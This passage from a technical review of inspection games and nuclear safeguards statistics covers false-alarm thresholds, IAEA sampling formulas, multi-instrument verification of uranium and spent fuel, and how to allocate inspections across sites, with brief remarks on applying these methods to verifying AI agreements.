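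None of these devices ensures that the inspector works carefully once it arrives. If hurried visits raised β from 0.5 to 0.6, an inspector who kept to its quota of 40% would have a detection probability of only 0.16, and the inspectee would again gain by violating. Outsiders can count visits much more easily than they can judge how thorough those visits are, so a plan that binds the inspector only to a number of visits may leave thoroughness, the more important quantity, unconstrained.

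Leshem and Tabbach find that committing first is sometimes worse for an enforcer than waiting to see how much non-compliance there is and then setting its effort to match. Which is better depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. This is consistent with von Stengel and Zamir, who compare leading with moving at the same time rather than with moving second. Waiting seems most useful for violations like speeding, which the police can measure before they decide how many patrols to send. A treaty inspector looking for a hidden violation usually has nothing to react to until it has inspected, although intelligence reports can sometimes give it a reason to look harder.

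### Measurements that can mislead in both directions

The inspections described so far could miss a violation but could not produce a false alarm, whereas real measurements can lead to both errors. For example, a plant may handle 400 kg of plutonium a year, with a standard deviation, or typical error, of 1% (4 kg) in its annual balance. In an honest year, the material unaccounted for follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on 0. If the state removes 8 kg and truthfully reports the smaller stock, the curve keeps its shape but its centre moves to 8 kg, two standard deviations higher. The curves overlap, so a reading of 5 kg could come from either.

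The inspector must choose a threshold above which it raises an alarm. A higher threshold lowers the false-alarm probability α but raises the non-detection probability β.

| Alarm threshold | α | β | Chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent honest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 kg | 0.10 | 0.24 | Almost 100% |
| 6.6 kg | 0.05 | 0.36 | 99% |
| 9.3 kg | 0.01 | 0.63 | 63% |
| 12.4 kg | 0.001 | 0.86 | 10% |

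With α at 0.01, the threshold is above the 8 kg that the state removes, so the inspector will miss the theft more often than not. With α at 0.05, the inspector will catch the theft almost two times out of three, but at least one of 100 honest parties will almost certainly face a false alarm. If one party in 100 were violating, only about 27% of alarms would be genuine at the 1% level and about 11% at the 5% level. An alarm from a test like this can therefore justify a closer look but not a penalty.

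Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. The inspector needs better evidence to reduce both. If the standard deviation fell from 4 kg to 2 kg, the two curves would lie four standard deviations apart, and an α of 0.01 would give a β of about 0.05.

The inspector can also waste evidence by choosing a poor test. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, identifies the best one. For each possible observation, the inspector divides the observation's probability after a violation by its probability under compliance. The inspector raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds a cut-off, set so that false alarms occur with the chosen probability α. No other test with the same or a lower α has a smaller probability β of missing a violation.

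In the plutonium example, the ratio rises steadily with the amount missing, so the best test is a single threshold. Avenhaus and Krieger give an example where a single threshold is not the best test. The measurement has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under compliance, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 after a violation. Very low readings are then suspicious too, because the larger standard deviation makes them more likely after a violation. With α = 0.05, an alarm for high readings alone detects about 37% of violations, while the Neyman-Pearson test, which raises an alarm at both extremes, detects about 40%.

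The lemma also shows how to combine measurements. Suppose the inspector takes two independent measurements at the plutonium plant and raises an alarm only if both exceed 6.6 kg. Then α falls to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and β is 0.59. Averaging the two readings, with a threshold that gives the same α, lowers β to 0.49. Requiring two separate alarms discards information because it treats a reading of 6.5 kg the same as a reading of 0. Its practical advantage is that the inspector needs the second measurement only after a first alarm, which happens one time in 20 at an honest plant.

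### When false alarms weaken the case for complying

False alarms also affect deterrence. Let e be what an honest inspectee loses from a false alarm, for instance through a halt in production or suspicion abroad. It is reasonable to assume that e is smaller than b, because further investigation clears the honest party. If the inspector always inspects, an honest inspectee expects to lose eα. A violator's expected payoff is still βd − (1 − β)b, so compliance is at least as good as violation when

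−eα ≥ βd − (1 − β)b, which rearranges to β(α) ≤ (b − eα)/(b + d).

The notation β(α) shows that β depends on the chosen α. Without false alarms, the right-hand side is b/(b + d), which is the earlier deterrence threshold expressed as a limit on missed violations. False alarms lower this limit because they reduce the reward for honesty. If an inspector accused everyone, an inspectee's only gain from being honest would be the difference between b and e.

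Suppose d = 1, b = 1 and e = 0.5 at the plutonium plant. With α = 0.05, the limit on β is (1 − 0.025)/2 = 0.49. The actual β is 0.36, so the state complies. With α = 0.01, the limit is just under 0.50 and the actual β is 0.63, so the state violates. An inspector who chose the lower α to spare honest states false alarms would therefore fail to deter the violation. The actual β equals the limit at an α of about 0.024, which corresponds to a threshold just below 8 kg.

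If the inspector inspects only with probability p, a violator escapes more often and an honest party faces fewer false alarms. The condition then becomes

p ≥ d/((1 − β)(b + d) − eα).

With a penalty of 4 and α = 0.05, the inspector must inspect on 31.5% of occasions, compared with 31.3% if false alarms did the inspectee no harm. At these values, false alarms affect the inspectee's decision much less than the chance of escaping detection does.

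False alarms matter more for the inspector's own incentives. Avenhaus analyses a game in which inspections are free but a false alarm costs the inspector something as well, which can be written as g. Without false alarms, full compliance is an equilibrium of this game as long as β is low enough, because an inspector that pays nothing for its visits has no reason to skip them. With false alarms, it does have a reason. Inspecting an honest party can only produce an embarrassing mistake, so the inspector would rather stay away, and both sides end up randomizing. In the notation used here, the violation rate is

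q = gα/(gα + (1 − β)(1 − a)).

If g = 0.1, a = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the inspectee violates about 1% of the time. The expected loss from false alarms now plays the role that the cost of a visit played in the earlier game.

Leadership again removes these violations. In Avenhaus's version, the inspector always inspects and publicly commits to a value of α. The inspectee complies if α is at least the value that makes the two sides of the condition equal, and violates otherwise. The inspector's loss is gα if the inspectee complies and at least a if it violates. The inspector therefore does best to announce the lowest α that still deters violation, which is 2.4% in the plutonium example.

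This commitment is more demanding than a promise to carry out inspections. If the announced plan works, nobody violates, and every alarm is false. The inspector and the governments behind it know this, but they still have to investigate each alarm as though it might be real. If they began to dismiss alarms, the effective threshold would be higher than the announced one, and violating might become worthwhile again. The temptation to dismiss an alarm is probably strongest when it concerns a friendly state or is expensive to investigate. The same problem would arise with other ambiguous evidence, such as measurements of AI workloads that could come from either permitted or forbidden work.

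### Choosing the false-alarm probability

Avenhaus and Krieger observe that inspectors usually set α at 0.01 or 0.05 by convention, as is common in medical and biological research. They argue that this convention suits safeguards less well because a false alarm there can have serious consequences for both sides.

In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) use the game itself to derive criteria for choosing α. The inspector announces a test procedure for a series of measurements, and the inspectee then decides whether to violate and how to spread the violation over the series. If neither side cares when an alarm comes, only α and β for the whole series matter, and the inspector can choose its procedure in two steps.

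The inspector first finds, for every possible α, the test with the smallest β. The inspectee will pick whatever pattern of violation the test is worst at detecting, so the inspector must minimize β against that pattern. The Neyman-Pearson lemma is not enough on its own, because it applies only to a single known form of violation. But in many cases the best test and the worst pattern are best replies to each other, and the inspector can then apply the lemma to that pattern. This first step doesn't require estimates of either side's gains or losses.

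The inspector then sets α so that the compliance condition holds with equality, −b + (b + d)β(α) + eα = 0. This requires knowing only the ratios b/e and d/e. In the plutonium example both ratios are 2, and α would still be 2.4% if all three stakes were ten times as large.

Because the criterion concerns the whole series, the inspector has to divide the allowed false-alarm probability among the tests. If it makes 12 independent monthly tests and wants an overall α of 5%, each test can have an α of only about 0.4%. If it used 5% for each test, an honest plant would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm during the year. Avenhaus and Okada also suggest that an inspector who doesn't care about speed can wait until the end of the series to raise an alarm, since each further measurement adds information.

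When both sides care about timing, Avenhaus and Okada replace the two probabilities with average run lengths, the average number of tests until an alarm. The inspector wants a long run when the inspectee is honest and a short one after a violation begins. If the tests are independent and use the same threshold, these averages are 1/α and 1/(1 − β). Suppose a violation shifts every monthly measurement by two standard deviations for as long as it continues. With α = 0.05, an honest plant has a false alarm every 20 months on average, and the inspector detects a violation after an average of 1.6 months. With α = 0.01, the figures are 100 months and 2.7 months. By this measure, the stricter standard looks better, because false alarms are five times rarer and detection takes only about a month longer. Whether that delay is too long depends on what the inspectee could finish in that time.

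The inspector chooses between such pairs much as before. For each run length under honesty, the inspector finds the test with the shortest run length under the worst violation, and then uses the inspectee's payoffs to select one pair. The inspector must also know how quickly the inspectee's losses from detection and from false alarms shrink with delay. The result relies on an approximation that holds only when these rates are small.

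Avenhaus and Okada concede that in practice it is often impossible to estimate even a range for the payoffs. Avenhaus and Krieger's method for choosing α requires similar information, and they report that nobody has applied it. In the game they study, the inspectee gains more the longer a violation goes undetected. For some payoffs, only a middle range of α deters the inspectee, and for others no value does.

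An inspector who doesn't know the payoffs can still take the first step, finding the best test for a given α. For the second step, choosing α, the inspector can at least work out which inspectees a conventional value would deter. At the plutonium plant, a state that stood to gain 1.5 instead of 1 would comply only if α were about 4.2% or higher. The conventional α of 5% would deter both this state and the original one, and the conventional 1% would deter neither.

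## How many items to check at a declared site

A test of a plant's annual balance gives one reading for the whole plant. If the plant keeps its material in separate containers, the inspector can also choose how many to check, and this choice largely determines the non-detection probability β. Suppose the operator declares N items and the contents of each, but has falsified r of them, which hold less than declared. The inspector draws n items at random and compares their contents with the declaration. The items could be uranium cylinders, missile canisters or logged units of computing work.

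In the simplest version, called attribute sampling, a check always reveals a falsified item and never flags a sound one. In *Attributes Sampling*, Avenhaus and Canty (1996) distinguish this from variables sampling, in which measurement errors can cause false alarms.

### The chance of drawing none of the falsified items

One falsified item in the sample is enough to expose the violation, so the inspector misses it only if the sample contains none of the r. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The inspector could draw C(N, n) different samples, and C(N − r, n) of them contain only sound items. The chance of a miss is therefore

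β = C(N − r, n)/C(N, n) = (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − r + 1)).

Statisticians call this a hypergeometric probability. Each factor in the product on the right corresponds to one falsified item. The first is outside the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If it is, all n sampled items are among the other N − 1, so the second is outside with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on.

None of these factors is larger than 1 − n/N, so β is at most (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this upper limit equal to the β that the inspector will accept, and solving for n, gives

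n = N(1 − β^(1/r)), rounded up.

This is the official formula in the IAEA's glossary, where r is the smallest number of items a violator would have to empty to obtain a goal amount M, usually one significant quantity. If each item holds an amount x, r is M/x, rounded up.

*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with 500 cylinders of enriched uranium that each hold 60 kg of uranium-235. A significant quantity is 75 kg, so a violator needs material from at least two cylinders. For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1, and the formula gives 500 × (1 − √0.1) = 341.9, or 342 checks. The exact chance of missing both cylinders is (158 × 157)/(500 × 499), or 9.9%.

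The inspector has to check more than two thirds of the store because, if it checked only half, it would have an even chance of missing each falsified cylinder and would miss both about a quarter of the time. Far fewer checks are enough when the violation involves more items, as the table shows for a store of 500 and a detection probability of 90%.

| Falsified items | Checks by the IAEA formula | Checks by the exact calculation |
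|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 450 |
| 2 | 342 | 342 |
| 10 | 103 | 102 |
| 50 | 23 | 22 |
| 100 | 12 | 11 |

The formula can give slightly too many checks but never too few. Krieger and Burr (2016), in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact calculation saves at most three checks in any case relevant to safeguards. A 1982 IAEA manual gives a closer approximation, which replaces N with N − (r − 1)/2 and reproduces every exact figure in the table. Saving three checks is worthwhile only if each check is expensive, for example if a sample has to go to a laboratory. Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, nevertheless propose the exact calculation for South Korea's own inspections, to reduce the burden on inspectors and plants.

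The number of checks depends mainly on the share of items that the violator must falsify. In a store of 5,000 cylinders, the inspector would need 3,419 checks to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of two emptied cylinders, but only 23 if the violator had to falsify 500. A large store therefore needs few checks for its size when each item holds little material. The 1982 manual describes a plant with 12,000 items of 20 kg of uranium each and a goal amount of 1,500 kg. A violator would have to empty 75 items to obtain that amount, and checking 470 items, about 4% of the store, gives a 95% chance of detection.

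The inspector can also save effort by accepting a lower detection probability. The IAEA commonly plans for 20%, 50% or 90%, which would take 53, 147 or 342 checks in the store of 500 cylinders. With the earlier stakes of d = 1 and b = 4, the deterrence threshold is 20%, so 53 checks on every occasion would just deter the inspectee from emptying two cylinders. If the inspectee would lose only as much from detection as it would gain from success, the threshold would be 50% and the inspector would need 147 checks.

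### Emptying a few items or shaving many

A violator can take a little material from each of many cylinders instead of emptying a few. This makes the sample more likely to include a falsified cylinder, but makes the inspector less likely to notice anything wrong with it. The detection probability therefore depends on both the selection probability, which is the chance that the sample contains a falsified item, and the identification probability, which is the chance that a measurement shows a selected item to be falsified. Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification*, point out that neither extreme, a few emptied items or a tiny loss from each of many, is necessarily the hardest violation to detect.

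Suppose the violator takes an equal share of M from each of r items. Each then lacks a fraction f = M/(xr) of its declared contents. The inspector's instrument has a relative error δ, meaning that its readings scatter around the true amount with a standard deviation of δ times that amount. Under the IAEA's rule, a reading more than 3δ below the declared value raises an alarm. With δ = 2%, for instance, the alarm threshold for a cylinder declared at 60 kg is 56.4 kg.

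The readings of a falsified item follow a bell curve centred on (1 − f)x, with a standard deviation of δ(1 − f)x. The alarm threshold is (1 − 3δ)x. The identification probability is the part of the curve below the threshold, which is

I = 1 − Φ((3δ − f)/((1 − f)δ)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its mean. If f = 3δ, the fraction in the formula is 0 and I is 50%. If the violator removes much less than 3δ, an alarm is unlikely.

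The sample may contain several falsified items, and the inspector detects the violation if it identifies any of them. Let S(i) be the hypergeometric chance that the sample contains exactly i falsified items. The detection probability is

P = 1 − Σ S(i) × (1 − I)^i,

where the sum runs over every possible i, including 0. The inspector does not know which r the violator has chosen, so the IAEA computes P across the range from a few emptied items to many slightly reduced ones and reports the lowest value. That is the right figure for a violator who knows the sampling plan and picks its best reply. It may be too pessimistic for one who doesn't.

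Bevill and colleagues assume three instruments for the enriched uranium, with relative errors of 15%, 2% and 0.1%. The next table shows each instrument's identification probability for different ways of taking 75 kg. The last column gives the detection probability if the inspector makes all 342 checks with the coarsest instrument.

| Cylinders falsified | Taken from each | I, 15% error | I, 2% error | I, 0.1% error | P, 342 checks with 15% error |
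|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 35% | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| 5 | 25% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| 16 | 7.8% | 0.4% | 84% | 100% | 4% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 0.2% | 4% | 100% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.25% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 31% | 38% |

The plan that gives a 90% chance of catching a theft from two cylinders gives only a 4% chance if the violator takes the same total amount from 16. An inspector who reported the 90% figure would greatly overstate how well the store was protected.

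The 38% in the last row is mostly due to random measurement error. Even a cylinder with nothing missing has about one chance in 740 of a reading low enough to trigger an alarm, so 342 checks at an honest site would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time. Removing 0.25% from every cylinder hardly changes that probability.

### Why inspectors combine several instruments

The inspector could measure all 342 cylinders with the most precise instrument, but precise measurements are usually slow or expensive. They are needed only to detect thefts that the coarser instruments miss, and those thefts involve many cylinders, so a small sample is likely to include one of the affected cylinders. In the example, 20 measurements with the 0.1% instrument, 248 with the 2% instrument and 74 with the 15% instrument keep the detection probability at 90% or more for every r. The total is still 342 because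 the violator may take a large amount from each of just two cylinders, and the inspector has to find one of them.

Sanborn's *Multi-Level Attributes Sampling Schemes for Material Accountancy Verification* showed how to combine any number of instruments in this way and still guarantee a given detection probability. The IAEA now has software to calculate such plans. Bevill, Binner and Norman's *SAMPLAN* describes a tool that looks for the cheapest mix of quick on-site measurements and precise laboratory analyses, counting costs such as inspectors' time, shipping and disruption to the plant.

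Precise measurements of spent fuel can take a long time. Reactor operators store used fuel assemblies (bundles of thin fuel pins) under water in ponds. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, consider a pond with 2,500 assemblies, each with 96 pins and 2 kg of plutonium. A violator who wants 8 kg of plutonium needs 384 pins, and could take all the pins from four assemblies, one pin from each of 384 assemblies, or something in between.

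Inspectors have three instruments for checking spent fuel assemblies. A simple viewer shows the glow of the fuel in the water and takes an experienced inspector about three seconds per assembly, but it reveals a theft only if every pin is gone. A digital version takes about a minute and reveals the loss of 30% or more of the pins. A gamma-ray scanner can reveal a single missing pin but takes about seven minutes, partly because the operator has to lift the assembly into it.

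These limits determine the violator's best options. It can take 28 pins from an assembly without the digital viewer revealing the loss, so it must take pins from 14 assemblies if only the scanner is to detect the loss. It can take 95 pins from an assembly without the simple viewer revealing the loss, and then needs five assemblies. If it takes all 96, it needs four. Applying the sampling formula to each case with β = 0.1, the inspector needs about 380 scans for the 14-assembly case, 923 checks with the scanner or the digital viewer for the five-assembly case, and 1,095 checks of any kind for the four-assembly case.

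The exact calculation requires one fewer scan, so the plan consists of 379 scans, 543 checks with the digital viewer and 172 with the simple one. An experienced inspector would need about 53 hours for these measurements, compared with about 128 hours to scan all 1,094 assemblies. Krieger and colleagues consider even 53 hours unrealistic. Lowering the target to 50% reduces the time to 17 hours.

An instrument of middling precision can nearly halve the number of scans an inspector needs. For a pond of 2,000 assemblies with 4 kg of plutonium each, Krieger and colleagues find that an inspector with only the scanner and the simple viewer needs 1,072 scans to reach a 90% detection probability. Replacing the simple viewer with the more precise digital viewer reduces this to 560. They also find that if the inspector checks all 2,000 assemblies, but only 20 with the scanner and the rest with the simple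 viewer, the detection probability is about 3%, because the violator can leave one pin in each assembly it robs and the simple viewer will still show spent fuel.

Joyce and colleagues checked these results by simulating 10,000 inspections for each version of the theft. For a plan of 100 checks, 25 of them scans, they confirmed that the violator does best to take 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, which gives inspectors only a 13% chance of detecting the theft. They also corrected an error by Krieger and colleagues, who had calculated that the order in which inspectors use the instruments can affect the result. Joyce and colleagues showed, by simulation and a new proof, that the order makes no difference.

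All these plans assume that the violator takes the same amount from each item it falsifies. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but a violator could take different amounts from different items. Krieger and colleagues give an example in which the violator takes 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of 10. A plan designed for a 50% detection probability detected this theft 91% of the time. They leave open whether equal amounts are always the hardest to detect.

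In fact they are not, even in the pond of 2,500. A violator who takes 95 pins from each of four assemblies and 4 pins from a fifth also obtains 384 pins. Only the scanner can reveal the loss from the fifth assembly, and the 90% plan catches the theft as a whole only about 87% of the time. The shortfall is small here, and it arises because a violator taking 95 pins per assembly needs a fifth assembly just for the last few pins. An inspector who wants a firm guarantee should still test a plan against unequal thefts and against thefts spread over several types of material.

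### How far to trust the identification probability

The formula for I assumes that an instrument's errors follow a bell curve. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021) tests this with detector measurements that experimenters took while removing plates one by one from research-reactor fuel. They fitted other curves to the results, including a step, where identification jumps from impossible to certain, and an S-shaped logistic curve. Joyce and colleagues consider the logistic curve the most realistic, partly because identification can depend on the inspector's judgment. The choice of curve matters most for thefts close to the alarm threshold, which a violator would often prefer.

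The formula for P also treats measurement errors as independent. If a badly calibrated instrument reads 5% too high all day, it can miss every falsified item in the sample for the same reason. More measurements with that instrument don't solve the problem, but a second instrument with a separate calibration might.

Checking items one at a time also wastes some information about small thefts. If the violator takes 0.25% from each of the 500 cylinders, an instrument with a 2% error can hardly detect the loss from any one of them. But the average of 250 such readings has a standard deviation of about 0.13%, roughly half the average shortfall. A test of the average with a 5% false-alarm probability would detect this theft 63% of the time. In *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023) study plans that add such a test to the usual item-by-item checks, and ask whether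 it would allow smaller samples. Averaging reduces only random errors, so a calibration error of 0.25% would be enough to hide the theft or to produce the same apparent shortfall at an honest site.

### What else the sample size assumes

The inspector must first decide on the smallest violation worth detecting. In the store of 500 cylinders, 342 checks give a 90% chance of catching a theft from two cylinders but only a 68% chance if the violator takes 60 kg by emptying just one. In the pond of 2,500 assemblies, reducing the goal amount from 8 kg of plutonium to the 4 kg that the US Department of Energy uses would raise the total number of checks from 1,095 to 1,710. If an agreement restricts something that has no equivalent of a significant quantity, its negotiators have to choose a goal amount before anyone can calculate a sample size.

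The formula also assumes that every item holds the same amount. Suppose the 500 cylinders hold 60 kg on average, but ten of them hold 80 kg. A violator can then take 75 kg from a single cylinder, and the chance of catching it falls from 90% to 68%. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) treats the contents of each item as random, so the number of items a violator must empty and the sample size needed to catch it are random too. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) shows how to adjust the sample for uneven weights.

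Inspectors limit this problem by stratification. They sort the items into groups (strata) with similar contents and measurement properties, and sample each group separately. If the inspector puts the ten large cylinders in a stratum of their own, it needs to check nine of them for a 90% chance of finding one that is falsified. The formula gives 336 checks for the other 490. The total is 345, so restoring the 90% takes only three more checks. However, the inspector has to learn which cylinders are large from the operator's declaration, and can't rely on that without some check on the declared sizes.

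The list of items must also be complete and the draw unpredictable. Even then, sampling fails if the operator can change the items after the draw. Measuring 342 cylinders may take days. If the operator learns which ones the inspector has chosen and can reach them first, it can refill an emptied cylinder with material from one already measured. The inspector would then find nothing missing, however many cylinders it checked. The IAEA uses seals and cameras to keep material in place until inspectors can measure it, and to make sure they count each item only once. If a seal is still intact at a later visit, the inspector may not need to measure the item again.

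An operator could also borrow material from another plant before a visit and return it afterwards. The IAEA can inspect both plants at the same time, so the same material can't be counted at both. At plants that make reactor fuel, inspectors can instead arrive at short notice on randomly chosen dates. The operator regularly sends its operating data to an electronic mailbox, so it has to commit to figures before it knows whether an inspector is coming. The short notice then leaves it little time to bring in material to match those figures.

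## Dividing inspections among sites and states

If an inspector protects one plant well, the state may just commit the violation at another. A state with several plants can pick the one where it expects to gain most, given the risk of detection. The inspector therefore has to consider all the plants together when deciding how often to visit each.

Suppose a state has three sites and can commit one violation at any of them. An undetected violation gives the state a payoff of 10 at site A, 5 at site B and 1 at site C. A detected violation gives it a payoff of −5 at any site. For now, a visit always reveals a violation, so the detection probability at a site equals the probability of a visit.

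### The allocation rule for one state

Let dᵢ be the gain at site i and Pᵢ the detection probability there. A violation at site i is then worth (1 − Pᵢ)dᵢ − Pᵢb, or dᵢ − Pᵢ(dᵢ + b). The state chooses the site where this value is highest. As with the airport patrol, the inspector does best to make all the sites it visits equally attractive, each worth the same amount, u, to the state. Setting dᵢ − Pᵢ(dᵢ + b) equal to u gives

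Pᵢ = (dᵢ − u)/(dᵢ + b).

Sites with a gain of u or less get no visits. The inspector's budget determines u, because the visit probabilities must add up to the number of visits the inspector can make.

In the example, the inspector starts with A. Visiting A one time in three lowers its value from 10 to 5, which is B's value without any visits. The inspector then has to cover both A and B, and once both are worth only 1, C as well.

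| Average number of visits | Detection probability at A, B, C | What the state can still gain (u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 10 |
| 0.33 | 0.33, 0, 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1 |
| 1.33 | 0.67, 0.5, 0.17 | 0 |

In an example where an undetected violation earns the state 10 at site A, 5 at B or 1 at C, and a detected one brings a penalty of 5, an inspector with one visit goes to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4. The state still violates, but its expected gain falls from 10 to 1. To deter violations at all three sites, the inspector must visit A with probability 10/15, B with probability 5/10 and C with probability 1/6, which takes 1.33 visits on average. The inspector can do this by visiting both A and B on a third of occasions and a single site on the rest, choosing A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. If each visit has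 a 20% chance of missing the violation, the average rises to 1.33/0.8 = 1.67 visits. Alternatively, raising the penalty from 5 to 8.75 would make one visit enough, provided that visits never miss a violation.

With only one visit, the inspector can leave C unguarded because the state can gain at most 1 there, and it can already gain that much at A or B. If the inspector moved 5 percentage points of coverage from A to C, a violation at A would be worth 1.75, and the state would violate there. Plans that spread the visit across all three sites more evenly also do worse. The state gains 5 at A if the inspector divides the visit equally, and about 1.9 at B if the inspector divides it in proportion to the gains.

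Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013), in *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*, proved a more general version of this rule and showed that the inspector has only one equilibrium plan when its effort falls short of full deterrence. In their example with seven sites, full deterrence takes 122 units of effort, and an inspector with 45 units should leave three sites uninspected.

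The rule also makes large problems manageable. An inspector who can visit ten of 100 sites has about 17 trillion sets of sites to choose from, but needs only 100 visit probabilities, one for each site. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, used this shortcut to plan patrols for large numbers of targets.

### When more effort does not help

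Some sites may be impossible to protect fully. If visits miss half of all violations, even constant inspection of A leaves a violation there worth 10 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5. The inspector should then also visit B half the time, which lowers the value of a violation at B to 2.5 too. Beyond these 1.5 visits, extra effort at B or C achieves nothing, because the state will violate at A. Deutsch and colleagues find the same effect when they limit how much effort the inspector can spend at two of their seven sites. Effort beyond 55 units is then useless, and the inspectee keeps a gain of 10. The inspector would do better to spend the money on better methods at the site that sets the limit.

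Deutsch and colleagues found that a larger budget can leave the inspector worse off. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.2 from a detected one, at any site, and does not announce its plan. With a budget of slightly less than one visit, the state violates at A and B equally often. The average detection probability is about 50%, and the inspector expects to lose 0.6. With slightly more than one visit, C becomes as attractive as the other two, and in equilibrium the state uses all three sites equally often. The average detection probability drops to about a third, and the expected loss rises to 0.73. Deutsch and colleagues compare this to the Braess paradox, in which adding a road slows down all the traffic.

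The result depends on how much harm a violation does at each site. Deutsch and colleagues leave that harm out of the payoff they plot because it does not affect either side's equilibrium strategy. But if a violation at C did much less harm than one at A, the inspector would welcome the shift. An inspector that can commit to a plan avoids the problem, because it can announce the plan it would have used with the smaller budget and leave the extra money unspent.

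### Estimating what each site is worth

The rule needs an estimate of each gain, and a wrong estimate can lead the inspector to neglect a site that matters. If a violation at C were worth 4 instead of 1, an inspector who left C alone would let the state gain 4. *Verifying the absence of undeclared activities* (Canty and Avenhaus, 1996) derives visit probabilities for locations within a state from a subjective assessment of each location's importance. Such a calculation gives a plan consistent with these assessments, but it can't correct them.

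In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, Ward and Schneider (2016) replace part of this judgment with a simulation. They model a plant that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. The inspector, who has a limited budget, chooses from measures based on the IAEA's current practices, and the state chooses from various ways to divert material or misuse the plant. For each pair of choices, the simulation calculates the detection probability. Ward and Schneider then weight this probability by the quantity and quality of the material the state would obtain.

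The analysis finds an equilibrium using a version of fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly chooses its best reply to the mix of choices the other has made so far, until neither has a reason to change. Repeating the analysis for states that value quantity and quality differently changes both sides' strategies. A state that wants material for one bomb quickly may use a plant differently from one that wants a large stock. An inspection plan designed for one state may therefore work less well against another, even if their plants are identical.

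Ward (2013), an earlier thesis with the same title, also modeled a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and considered an attacker who might target either plant. The best plan made the two plants equally unattractive to the attacker, as the allocation rule requires. This agreement is reassuring because the simulation includes many more inspection measures and types of violation than the formula.

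### How effort grows with the number of sites

Suppose a state has N identical sites, with d = 1 and b = 4 at each, so that the deterrence threshold is 20%. If the whole violation fits into one site, the inspector has to visit every site with a probability of at least 20%. This takes 20 visits for 100 sites and 200 visits for 1,000. In general, the inspector needs

N × d/((1 − β)(d + b))

visits, so the effort grows in proportion to N. An inspector who had only 20 visits for 1,000 sites would reach a detection probability of 2%, and a violation would be worth 0.9 to the state. To deter the state with those 20 visits, someone would have to raise the penalty from 4 to 49.

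The inspector needs far fewer visits if the violation requires many sites at once, because finding any one of them exposes the whole violation. The calculation is the same as for falsified items in a store, with sites in place of items. The table shows how many sites the inspector must visit, assuming perfect detection.

| Sites the violation requires | 20% threshold, 100 sites | 20% threshold, 1,000 sites | 50% threshold, 100 sites | 50% threshold, 1,000 sites |
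|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 50 | 500 |
| 10 | 3 | 22 | 7 | 67 |
| A tenth of all sites | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

If the violation always needs a tenth of the sites, three visits are enough to reach the 20% threshold whether the state has 100 sites or 1,000. If it always needs ten sites, the number of visits again grows roughly in proportion to N, though from a much lower level. The number of visits needed to verify an AI agreement would therefore depend heavily on whether a forbidden training run could fit into a single data center.

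This advantage disappears if one discovery does not expose the rest. Dahan, Sela and Amin (2017), in *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, study a utility company that moves a limited number of detectors around a network, such as gas pipelines, while an attacker hits several components at once. The utility wants to detect as many attacks as possible, and the attacker wants to maximize the number that go undetected. In equilibrium, the utility detects the same share of attacks however many the attacker makes, up to a limit set by the layout of the network. A state that could blame each discovered site on a rogue operator and carry on elsewhere would be in a similar position to this attacker, so the inspector could no longer rely on the savings in the table.

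Dahan and colleagues also allow one detector to watch several components. If ten detector positions together cover the whole network, a utility that picks five of them at random watches each component at least half the time, even if the network has thousands of components. The effort required then depends on how many positions it takes to cover the network. Treaty inspectors could save effort in the same way if they could check several sites from one place.

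### Splitting one violation between stores

A violator can also spread a theft over several stores, just as it can take a little from many items instead of emptying a few.

Bevill and colleagues calculate an example for a large enrichment plant whose cylinders are divided into three strata, for depleted, natural and enriched uranium. A state could obtain one significant quantity by taking 20,000 kg of depleted uranium, 10,000 kg of natural uranium, or enriched uranium containing 75 kg of uranium-235, and enriching it further. Under a plan with 137 measurements in total, the chance of detecting a theft of one significant quantity from a single stratum is lowest for natural uranium, at 13.2%.

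The state can reduce this to 11.2% by taking about 80% of a significant quantity from the enriched stratum and 20% from the depleted one. The enriched stratum is the store of 60 kg cylinders from the sampling examples, where a theft of 75 kg involves at least two cylinders. By taking just under 60 kg, the state needs to open only one. The inspector measures 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so the chance of finding this one is 8.8%. The theft of the remaining fifth from the depleted stratum has a 2.6% chance of detection. The state escapes only if inspectors miss both thefts, so the overall detection probability is

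1 − (1 − 0.088) × (1 − 0.026) = 11.2%.

The weaker of these two strata would have given a detection probability of 15.5% on its own. Natural uranium, the weakest stratum of all, is not part of the best split, so an inspector who looked only for the weakest stratum and strengthened it would have missed the state's best option.

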